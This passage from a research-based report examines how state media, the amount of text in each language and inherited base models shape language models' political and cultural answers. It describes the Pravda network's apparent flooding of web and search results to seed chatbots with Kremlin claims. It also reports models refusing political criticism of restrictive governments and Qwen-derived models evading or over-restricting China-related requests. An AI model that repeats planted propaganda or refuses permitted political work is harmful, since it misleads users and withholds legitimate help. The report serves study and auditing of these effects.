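If state control of the media causes the gap, the same gap should appear wherever governments control the press. The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. This rule excludes languages such as Spanish and Arabic, whose web text comes from many countries with different media systems. Four American models answered about 134 questions on each country's government, institutions and leaders, once in the national language and once in English.

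The lower a country ranked in the World Press Freedom Index, the more models tended to favour its government when asked in the national language rather than English. The lowest group includes Turkey, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. In the freest countries, such as Norway and Estonia, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern mostly disappeared when models were asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so low press freedom is not simply associated with flattering answers about every country. The pattern also held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, with one exception for Claude Sonnet.

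All of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. In 2026 the team repeated three of the studies on newer systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Messing, a co-author of the paper, reports that answers in a country's national language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Every model still described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

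The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases, but the rise is hard to interpret because the test changed too. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion website, the team told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas the older chat models had a simpler instruction and a limit of 64. The scoring now accepts a match anywhere in the reply, so longer replies have more chances to match. These changes may explain some of the increase, though larger models also tend to memorise more.

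The team also began to exclude questions that a model refused in either language. *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site, gives refusal rates of 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The exclusion can hardly affect GPT-5.5's result, but DeepSeek's result covers only the two-thirds of questions that it answered.

DeepSeek's results also show why the gap between a model's Chinese and English answers is a poor measure of its overall bias. Its Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English answer in only 59% of comparisons, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. *Model Audit* explains that DeepSeek's English answers already praise China's political system in official terms. When the team compared models within each language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both.

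### Other explanations for the gap

The first three studies show that state text is in public training collections, that commercial models have seen some of it, and that it can change a model's answers. They do not show that it causes the gap between languages in commercial models. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state media control best explains all six.

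An alternative explanation is that people who write in Chinese are kinder to China than people who write in English, even without an official script. The third study partly supports this, since random Chinese web pages also moved Llama 2 in China's favour. But the state had influenced those pages too, because censors had already removed much of the criticism. The sixth study gives a stronger reason to doubt the explanation. If writers in every nation flattered their own country, Norwegian answers should favour Norway, and they don't. However, countries with a free press differ from the others in many ways, including wealth and the amount of text online. Waight and colleagues also note that competing newspapers tend to publish negative news. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the press in free countries criticising its own government.

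*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) found a similar pattern that state control explains less well. Chupilkin had GPT, Claude and Gemini models rate ten statements that took Russia's side in the war in Ukraine and ten that took Ukraine's, in 112 languages. The score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to +100.

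The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts: −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. Countries whose languages produced less pro-Ukrainian answers tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies. Latvia and Poland, where the press is fairly free, were near the pro-Ukrainian end. Ordinary public opinion in each language could produce this pattern. The pattern supports the view that training text shapes political answers, but also suggests that such differences can arise without a government scripting the news. Chupilkin suggests wartime propaganda as a possible cause but did not trace any of it through training data.

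A weak lean towards Ukraine may reflect a model's poor grasp of the language rather than sympathy for Russia. The weakest lean, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online. A model that understands the statements poorly may rate them all near the middle, which brings the score closer to zero.

A more serious objection is that a model may use the language of a question to guess who is asking. Given a Chinese prompt, it might assume that the user lives in China and write what it expects such a reader to want or Chinese law to allow. Models sometimes apply local speech laws to people elsewhere. Osmonbekov (2026), in the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes tests by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. Its researchers, working from Australia, asked ten models for political criticism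 of various governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the Thai king, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch.

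The third study rules out this objection for Llama 2. All versions of the model received the same Chinese questions, so only the added text could have made their answers differ. The objection still applies to commercial models. A model that adapts to its supposed audience would produce the results of the fourth and fifth studies. It could also produce those of the sixth if it is more deferential when the user seems to live under a government that punishes criticism. To separate the two explanations, testers have to state where the user lives as well as vary the language, as some later studies do.

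The last difficulty is that nobody outside the companies knows how much state text they use or what they do to the model afterwards. The second study shows that the models saw some state text, but not that it shaped their answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists developers' choices and the mix of users in each language as other possible causes of differences between languages, and does not separate them from training data. Bladon and Bent, who compared base models with their post-trained versions, attribute geopolitical bias mainly to post-training. An outside tester can therefore show that an American model favours Beijing more in Chinese, but it is much harder to show that Chinese state media is the cause.

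### Text written for models to find

Waight and colleagues think that this influence on foreign models has so far been unintended, but they worry that governments will start to publish with models in mind. Russia may already be doing so. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that they republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts their output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers and called the tactic "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network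 and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. Working from Manchester and Bern, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok thirteen prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues attribute these cases to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have covered so little that a chatbot finds mainly propaganda.

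Thirteen prompts are a small sample, and both teams chose prompts about Russian narratives, so neither percentage shows how often ordinary users would meet this material. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of pages will fill many data voids whether or not it intends to. Waight and colleagues propose a condition similar to a data void. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, in consistent wording, in a language that has little other training text and few users outside one country. By that reasoning, state media is more likely to influence answers about a local dispute in a small language than answers about the war in English.

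The Pravda case is doubtful evidence about training. NewsGuard's own report, as quoted by Meduza (2025), describes an attempt to infiltrate chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning the pages they find through web search. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says such searches often lead to state media because it is free to read, while many large Western outlets are behind paywalls (FDD, 2026). The Alliance for Securing Democracy says that text from the Pravda network also enters training data, but a chatbot that links to a Pravda page probably found it through web search. Where a service allows it, a tester can turn off web search and ask again. If the claim disappears, search was the likely source.

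A government could also supply training text directly by giving developers a cleaned dataset. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, released a free collection called WanJuan in 2023 and advertised it as aligned with mainstream Chinese values. Later WanJuan collections cover languages such as Thai, Vietnamese and Arabic. A small company in Thailand might well use one, since cleaning web text is expensive. But the release of a dataset does not show that anyone abroad trained on it, or that it changed a model's politics. To test for a political effect, a researcher could adapt the Llama 2 experiment by training one copy of an open-weight model on the Thai part of WanJuan and another on the same amount of ordinary Thai web text, then comparing their answers about China.

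### Filtering Russian text in Latvia

Developers in smaller countries can also choose what to leave out of their training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model that the Latvian company Tilde trained for 34 European languages. The developers worried that Russian state propaganda had polluted the web text. They first removed pages from blacklisted websites, including sites that European authorities such as Latvia's media regulator had banned. The remaining Russian text still contained a good deal of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so they used a program to sort it into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.

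This second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The final collection still had 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, compared with 9.8 billion of Latvian before the developers repeated some Latvian text to increase its share. The filter could also catch propaganda that other sites had copied, which a blacklist would miss.

The disadvantage is that it selects text by subject, regardless of who wrote it. It would remove an exiled Russian journalist's article about the war along with the state's version, and it would also remove a Russian-language history of the Soviet deportations from Latvia. The model may then have little Russian text to draw on when someone asks about these subjects in Russian, which matters in a country with a large Russian-speaking minority. It might carry over what it learned in Latvian or English, or it might do badly. The five benchmarks that Bergmanis and colleagues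 used for the base model can't show which, because they cover grammar, reading and school or general knowledge.

The filter is also deliberate steering, since the developers chose it for its political effect and relied partly on official lists of banned sites. It differs from the Chinese rules because Tilde published its method, and anyone who disagrees can train a model on the same public collections without the filter.

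## The view that English-language text makes Western norms the default

Tilde's developers decided which subjects their model should not learn about in Russian. Developers have little reason to make such decisions about weddings, meals or office manners, but a model can still favour one group of countries on these subjects because more of its training text comes from them. This corpus bias involves no political intent. It could also explain why Chinese companies' models answer questionnaires on values much as Americans do, which steering does not explain.

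### How amounts of text become defaults

English makes up about half of the text on the web, according to Common Crawl figures cited in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) counts 3.1 billion lines of English and 0.96 billion lines of Arabic in the public collection mC4, although the two languages have about the same number of native speakers.

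When a question names no country, the model tends to assume the setting that most often appeared with similar words in training. Suppose that 60% of the weddings in its training text are Western and the rest come from many other places. A model that always writes the likeliest continuation will describe a Western wedding every time, so a modest majority in the text becomes a universal default in the answers. Similarly, a model may treat marriage as a decision for the couple alone, religion as a private matter, Christmas as the obvious holiday and American tax rules as the ones that apply. If most of the emails in its training text are American, it will treat their tone as the standard for good writing.

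The language of a text is only a rough guide to where it comes from. Nigerians and Filipinos also write in English, so their questions give the model no linguistic hint that American customs don't apply. More text does not always help. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* tested how well models found names, dishes and other culturally specific terms in a passage. The models did best on terms that occur between about 1,000 and 100,000 times in the training collection, and worse on rarer and very common ones. The drop for common terms was steeper in Arabic, where more of the terms from Arab culture were very common. This may be partly because many Arabic names are also ordinary words.

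### Comparing a model's answers with a country's

To find out whose values a model's answers resemble, researchers borrow questions from surveys of people. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, developed this method at the American company Anthropic. They used 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, work and politics. The method has three steps:

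1. Put each question to the model and record the probability it gives each answer.
2. Work out what share of people in each country chose each answer.
3. Compute how similar the two sets of percentages are for each question, then average over all the questions.

For the third step, Durmus and colleagues use one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. Let P be the model's probabilities, Q the country's shares and M the average of the two. Then:

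similarity = 1 − √(½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M))

Here D(P, M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all the answers, and D(Q, M) is the same sum with Q in place of P. The similarity is 1 if the model and the country match exactly and 0 if they have no answer in common.

One question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The table uses the published figures for people who chose the economy and, for simplicity, counts everyone else as choosing democracy.

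| | Strong economy | Good democracy | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.35% | 98.65% | |
| United States | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0.55 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 16.92% | 0.22 |

For the United States, M is 21.3% for the economy and 78.7% for democracy. That gives D(P, M) = 0.267 and D(Q, M) = 0.145. Their average is 0.206, its square root is 0.454, and one minus that is about 0.55. For Russia, the two values of D are 0.694 and 0.512, and the same steps give 0.22.

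The model's answer is closer to the American one, but the score also depends on how confident the model is. A model that gave each answer a probability of 50% would score 0.92 with the United States and 0.70 with Russia, so it would look both more American and more Russian than the real model. Post-trained models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, while no country's population is that uniform in its answers. The score is therefore safer for comparing countries for one model than for comparing models for one country.

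### From GPT-3 to current models

Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model trained mostly on English text. Its answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories. It used ten survey questions that place a population on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as tolerance and gender equality). All five models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10.

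"Western" therefore describes this default better than "American". The result is also slightly hard to explain by the amount of text alone, because Finns write very little of the English-language web. People who write online may be more secular and tolerant than their compatriots, or post-training may push models further in that direction. Tao and colleagues list the English prompts, the training text and the values of the American developers as possible causes.

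The lean has persisted in newer models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the test in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* on twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four small Chinese ones. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all landed in its self-expression half, although changing the prompt's tone could move a model by as much as 2.4 units.

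The biggest change is in how well models describe a country once the prompt names it. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how a population would answer the survey. When the prompt said only "a population of adults", the estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. When it named the country, the average distance fell to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. Their map has a different scale from Tao and colleagues'.

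The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so even an answer at the exact centre would miss by about that much on average. Only the remaining 0.09 to 0.22 of the first figure suggests a cultural default.

Naming the country reduced the distance by 61% to 71% for these four models, compared with about 35% for GPT-4o in Tao and colleagues' study. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the prompts, since Tao and colleagues told the model to answer as a person from the country, while Daryani and colleagues asked the models to estimate the population's answers.

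### Advice, sentence completion and writing help

Researchers also test the advice models give in ordinary use, since few people ask a chatbot to rate divorce on a scale from 1 to 10. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, such as a career that the user's parents oppose or an arranged marriage. The users were presented as coming from ten countries. Two other language models scored each reply from 1 (family and community come first) to 5 (the individual comes first). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from each reply's score a score for the user's country based on the World Values Survey.

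On average, the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, with gaps of 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. The gap was largest on women's careers after marriage and on arranged marriage. But when users asked whether to challenge a manager, the models advised slightly more deference than expected from the surveys.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The survey questions match the dilemmas only loosely. For example, the study compares advice on an arranged marriage with a country's attitude to divorce. The gap for Germany was 0.68, not far below India's, so part of the average gap probably reflects how the two scales are aligned. Japan had the only negative gap, −0.43. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models had learned an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society. But Japan also had the most individualist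 survey score of the ten countries, above the United States, so even advice that hardly varied between countries could have scored below it.

Sentence completion can test for cultural bias without a survey or a judge. For *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023), Naous, Ryan and colleagues collected 628 Arabic sentences from social media and removed one culturally specific word from each, such as the name of a dish, drink or person. In 250 of them, the setting is plainly Arab. One mentions "my Arab cooking skills" just before the missing dish. Naous and colleagues also compiled about 20,000 Arab and Western words that could fill the gaps.

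The Cultural Bias Score pairs every Arab word with every Western word of the same type and gives the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the Western word a higher probability. Fifty Arab dishes and fifty Western dishes make 2,500 pairs, so if the Western dish is more probable in 1,250 of them, the score is 50%. In the plainly Arab sentences, a good model should score close to 0%. The 16 models scored between about 40% and 65%, roughly the same as in sentences with no cultural cue. A model whose predictions were unaffected by culture would score about 50%, so these results are stronger evidence that the models fail to use an obvious cue than that they favor Western things.

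Models trained only on Arabic text also scored high. To find out why, Naous and colleagues trained a simple model, which only counts four-word sequences, on each of six Arabic text collections. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western score, and those trained on local news and on tweets had the least Western. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects, and much of the Arabic web may be machine-translated from English and other languages. A model trained without English text will therefore still pick up some Western norms, particularly if its developer relies on Wikipedia as a high-quality source. *Camellia* (2025) extended this kind of test to nine Asian languages and found that multilingual models still adapted poorly to local culture.

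Writing assistants can introduce Western defaults into what people write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write short English texts about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. About half of them, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

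The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. The average similarity in meaning between the two groups' texts, as computed by a program, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A second program guessed the writer's country correctly 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, so the suggestions removed most of what had distinguished the Indian emails from the American ones, even though the emails did not mention festivals or dishes.

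The suggestions also made Americans write more like one another, so some of this convergence is unrelated to Western norms. But the suggestions moved Indians towards unaided American writing more than they moved Americans towards unaided Indian writing. Accounts of Diwali written with suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings and leave out the worship of the goddess Lakshmi.

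The evidence that people changed their actual preferences is weak. No Indian participant chose sushi without suggestions, and three did with them. The share who wrote about Christmas barely changed, from 12.5% to 13.9%.

### Everyday norms in Chinese-built models

On questionnaires, models from Chinese companies also mostly give answers that reflect Western values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* traces the similarity to a few subjects. Models from both countries gave high ratings to statements about caring for others and preventing harm, as American respondents did. They also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. On the World Values Survey questions, the Chinese models leaned towards American answers less than the American models did, but the difference was about a tenth the size of the lean.

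Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, reached a similar result with another survey, which scores national cultures on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They questioned two DeepSeek models and four OpenAI models in English and Chinese, telling them to answer as an American, as a Chinese person or as nobody in particular. Both DeepSeek models' answers were closer to those of the United States than to those of China in all six combinations of language and instruction. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came closest to China, when questioned in Chinese.

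Not every Chinese model fits this pattern. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) measured the same six dimensions from models' responses to debate statements. Alibaba's Qwen was close to Chinese values on all six, while DeepSeek resembled the American models on some. The paper suggests that DeepSeek's developers may have had international users in mind. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and a Chinese image generator with their OpenAI counterparts. It found that the developer's country often did not predict the cultural pattern, which was sometimes the opposite of what one would expect.

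A model's answers about customs may match the culture of its developer's country more closely than its answers about moral values do. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023), an early version of ERNIE scored 7.6 for giving answers that suit Chinese culture when asked in Chinese to name things such as holidays, while GPT-4 scored 1.8. Yet ERNIE's answers in Chinese to World Values Survey questions, which cover topics such as divorce, were closer to those of English speakers (a distance of 0.11) than to those of Chinese people (0.24).

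This combination fits the view that English text sets the default, provided that Chinese developers train on a lot of it, but training on the output of American models could also explain it. A developer's instructions to avoid harm could also raise the ratings for care on their own.

### Changing the language or naming the country

Asking a model questions in one's own language does little to reduce its Western default on values. When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the model's answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tests several remedies on newer models, using 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages and thirteen countries. The table gives the average change compared with asking in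 English without naming a country. Positive numbers mean the answers moved closer to those of local people. Before any remedy, the average gap between the models' answers and local people's was 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Local language only | User says "I am from" the country | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 |
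| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.034 |

The best result removed only about a fifth of the gap. The improvement was greatest on religion, where differences between countries are large and well known. The models did much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4's answers, for instance, did not reflect how much Chinese respondents say they trust their institutions.

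Wedgwood and colleagues tested three models built for particular languages: Jais (Arabic), YandexGPT (Russian) and Airavata (Hindi). Overall, none of them predicted local answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini. All three are much smaller, so these results do not show that local training text is useless.

In the advice study, when the user's country was already known, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly less individualist and Gemini's slightly more individualist.

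Naming the country can also replace one error with another. Tao and colleagues found that it brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of 71% of countries. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The model Durmus and colleagues tested replaced a Western default with a stereotype of Russia. It gave a probability of 0.8% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the probability rose to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians had given that answer, the same share as in the United States.

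Current models make smaller errors of this kind, but their accuracy varies by country. Daryani and colleagues found an average error of 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia. The models' picture of a country was also somewhat out of date, most closely matching a survey from 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one.

### Which defaults do harm

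A default is fairly harmless if users can see it, can correct it in a few words and lose little if they don't. Someone who wants to write about biryani can ignore a suggestion of pizza. Naous and colleagues accept that there may be no single right default when a sentence gives no cultural cue, since an Arabic speaker living in Europe may prefer the local default.

A Western default is harder to excuse when the user has already supplied the context, as when some models proposed an alcoholic drink in an Arabic sentence that mentioned Islamic prayer. It is also worse when the user cannot easily notice or change it. A third-country user can tell a chatbot where they live, but an email program that completes sentences usually offers no way to do so, and few people would notice that their request for leave had begun to sound American. Errors about law are harmful because they can cause the user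 to lose money or a job.

Values are more difficult, because differing from the national average is not necessarily a fault. Wedgwood and colleagues stress that matching survey answers more closely does not make a model morally or politically right. Many Chinese respondents rate corporal punishment as more justifiable than the models do, and a developer could reasonably decline to change the models' answer. The average also hides disagreement within a country. A Nigerian woman who asks a chatbot whether to give up her job after marrying may already know what most people around her think, and may be asking the chatbot for that reason.

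For advice, then, it makes more sense to check whether a reply takes the user's circumstances into account than whether it matches a survey. The chatbot could support this woman's wish to keep working and still discuss how her family might react and what help she could find in Nigeria. If it gives her the same reply it would give someone in California, the advice is poor whichever choice it recommends.

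## The view that models inherit norms from earlier models and datasets

Developers rarely build a chatbot entirely from raw text. They often start from a base model that another company released, reuse public sets of example answers, or have an existing chatbot write new ones. The new chatbot can inherit defaults from these sources. This is a form of what economists call path dependence, in which an early and partly accidental choice persists because it is hard to change.

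### Why an early choice can persist

Paul David, an economic historian, illustrated the idea in 1985 with the QWERTY keyboard. In David's account, its designers arranged the letters partly to keep the typewriter's metal bars from jamming. Typists learned that layout, offices bought machines their typists could use, and new typists learned on those machines. Keyboards no longer have metal bars, but the layout remains because switching would mean retraining almost everyone. Other economists later disputed David's evidence that a rival layout was faster, so QWERTY may not be the worse layout.

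In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur used a simple mathematical model to show how chance can settle such a contest. Suppose developers can choose between two base models, A and B. Half of them prefer A by 10 points and half prefer B by 10 points, and they choose one after another in random order. Each earlier user makes a model worth 1 point more to the next developer, because popular models attract more tools and guides. A developer who prefers B will still choose A when

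users of A − users of B > 10

After that, every newcomer picks A, so the lead can only grow. One side eventually gets such a lead, but nobody can predict which.

In practice, developers choose a base model less randomly, though often for reasons unrelated to politics. Ito and Takaguchi (2025) report in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* that Alibaba's Qwen appealed to Japanese companies because it handled Japanese well and its licence allowed commercial use, while Meta's licence for Llama was more restrictive. Meta's licence terms may therefore have helped bring a Chinese model's political answers into Japanese products.

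### How norms pass from one model to the next

The most direct channel is a reused base model. A company downloads an open-weight model and trains it further, so the new model starts with what the old one learned. Ito and Takaguchi counted 19 such models from six Japanese companies by July 2025, all based on the Chinese models Qwen or DeepSeek. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, cites a figure of roughly 2,800 models derived from Qwen, including a Brazilian legal research platform. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese developers also first built on Llama, an American model.

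Models can also inherit norms from instruction datasets, the collections of example questions and answers used in post-training. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) gives an example of how much these datasets can contain without developers noticing. The developers of a model called Tülu 2 meant to train it on English, but about 13% of their examples were in other languages. Most of these came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT. This accidental training made the model better at answering questions in most of the languages that Ryan and colleagues tested, but it became worse in Bengali, which had only 71 examples.

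Developers also train models directly on answers written by another company's model, a method called distillation. The new model learns the other model's facts and skills, but may also learn to assume a US setting or to call every dispute complex.

Rater guidelines can spread in a similar way, even to developers who have never read them. OpenAI's early raters were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and their judgements helped shape its later models. Other developers then used GPT-4 instead of human raters, and it supplied the ratings for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied.

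Benchmarks pass on norms less directly, by rewarding some kinds of knowledge. The widely used test MMLU includes American history and questions modelled on the US bar exam, so a Chinese company that wants a high score has a reason to teach its model American law. This might help explain why Chinese models assumed US rules in Wang and Suresh's test, though their results cannot confirm it. In 2024 a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University released 2,100 questions for safety testing, 700 of them on "socialist core values". A foreign developer who used the set to improve a model's safety score could import the Chinese definition of a safe answer.

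### What this view predicts

If models inherit norms, a model's leanings should depend on the earlier models and datasets it was built from, regardless of its owner's nationality. Suppose two Japanese companies serve the same customers under the same laws, but one builds on Qwen and the other on Llama. Their models should give different answers about Taiwan. If the leanings came from steering by the owner's government instead, the answers should not differ in this way. If they came from corpus bias, the answers should differ only if the companies also used different text of their own.

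The leaning should also persist when the rule or intention that first produced it no longer applies. China's Measures do not bind a company in Tokyo, which is free to train its model to discuss Tiananmen. If the model still refuses, the Measures have influenced a model outside their jurisdiction.

### Chinese refusals in Japanese models

Ito and Takaguchi tested four Japanese models derived from Qwen, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama. They asked the models, in Chinese, 300 questions from the Chinese safety test, all on subversion, national security or separatism. A program counted an answer as evasive if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot answer" or "as an AI language model".

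The Chinese models were evasive on 40.7% of the questions, the Japanese ones on 11.7% and the Llama models on 5.8%. But the Japanese figure is an average of four models that differed widely. Two were never evasive, one was evasive on 11% of questions and one on 35.7%. The nine Qwen models ranged from 29.7% to 67%, so the most evasive Japanese model behaved much like a Qwen model.

The rates alone are weak evidence of Chinese influence, because many of the questions are requests a cautious model might refuse anyway, such as how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence. The 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 was evasive on 21.3% of the questions. The wording of the answers is stronger evidence. When asked about organising separatist activity in Taiwan, one Japanese model cited China's constitution and said Taiwan was an inseparable part of China, which a Japanese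 company has no obvious reason to teach its model.

The two models without evasive answers show that a descendant can lose its parent's evasiveness. Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why, since all four models had received further training on Japanese text. The starting point may have mattered, because some of the 19 Japanese models began as Qwen base models and others as finished assistants, which would already have learned to refuse. The questions were in Chinese, so the results do not show how the models answer their actual customers in Japanese.

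*Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, is more pessimistic. In its tests, developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove official guidance from them. However, the amount of guidance to remove depends on the original model. For example, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) quotes the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answering "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

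### Decision models with a Chinese foundation

The newest evidence concerns decision models, which give software a probability for each of a few possible actions instead of writing to a user. A recruitment program might give the model a job description and a CV and get back the probabilities of hiring and rejecting the candidate. In November 2026 Max Balafoutis, Alex Colville and Shelly Shih published tests of such models in The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. According to IANS's *Biased Chinese AI models gain ground as firms look to cut costs* (2026), they found a marked bias towards the Chinese Communist Party's politics in models built on a Chinese foundation, including models from Western companies.

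In the hiring test, these models tended not to choose candidates whose personal interests included support for Xinjiang's independence. In the moderation test, they were likely to remove jokes about Xi Jinping from a discussion board. Both results matter more in practice than a slanted chatbot answer, because a rejected candidate never sees the model's reply and has no reason to suspect China's influence.

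IANS gives no figures for either test. A model might also mark down any applicant who lists a separatist cause as a hobby, so the fair comparison is with an otherwise identical CV that mentions, for example, Scottish independence.

*Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports a test of this kind using 496 pairs of requests. Each pair has one request about China and one about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. The models rated how strongly each request should be restricted, from 0 to 100. The bias score is the average rating for the requests about China minus the average for the others. OpenAI's decision model scored −0.2 and Google's +5.1, while 16 of the 17 models based on Qwen scored between +10 and +23.

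The table groups the results by the version of Qwen each company used. It leaves out a model from the company Nace (+12.6), the only one built on its base model.

| Version of Qwen | Extra restriction of requests about China |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Base Labs +1.3, StartLux +11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | h2o.ai +11.6, StartLux +11.9, Perplexity +14.1, vLLM +18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AutoTrust +11.4, StartLux +11.4, Base Labs +12.0, Cloudflare +15.8, vLLM +20.4 |
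| Qwen3.8-27B | Cloudflare +10.1, AutoTrust +12.2, Perplexity +16.0, vLLM +23.1 |

A model built on Qwen will probably have a bias, but the foundation doesn't predict how large it will be. The vLLM project's models have the largest score in each of the three groups where they appear, so something in that project's own training or setup probably adds to the bias. Base Labs' smallest model has almost no bias, although StartLux's model with the same foundation scores +11.0. The Base Labs model is the more accurate of the two on a public benchmark, so low capability doesn't explain its low bias score.

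Leybovich's company, Hirundo, also changed only the Qwen part of each model. For the 16 models with a clear bias, this removed between 46% and 82% of it, and no model lost more than a point of accuracy. This is good but not conclusive evidence that much of the bias was in the inherited part. Each company's own training may have altered that part too, and changing it could offset a bias that arose elsewhere. Hirundo sells this kind of repair and created the test pairs, so a repeat with someone else's pairs would be useful. A decision model that the same companies built on a non-Chinese foundation would be an even better comparison.

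### American leanings from shared training

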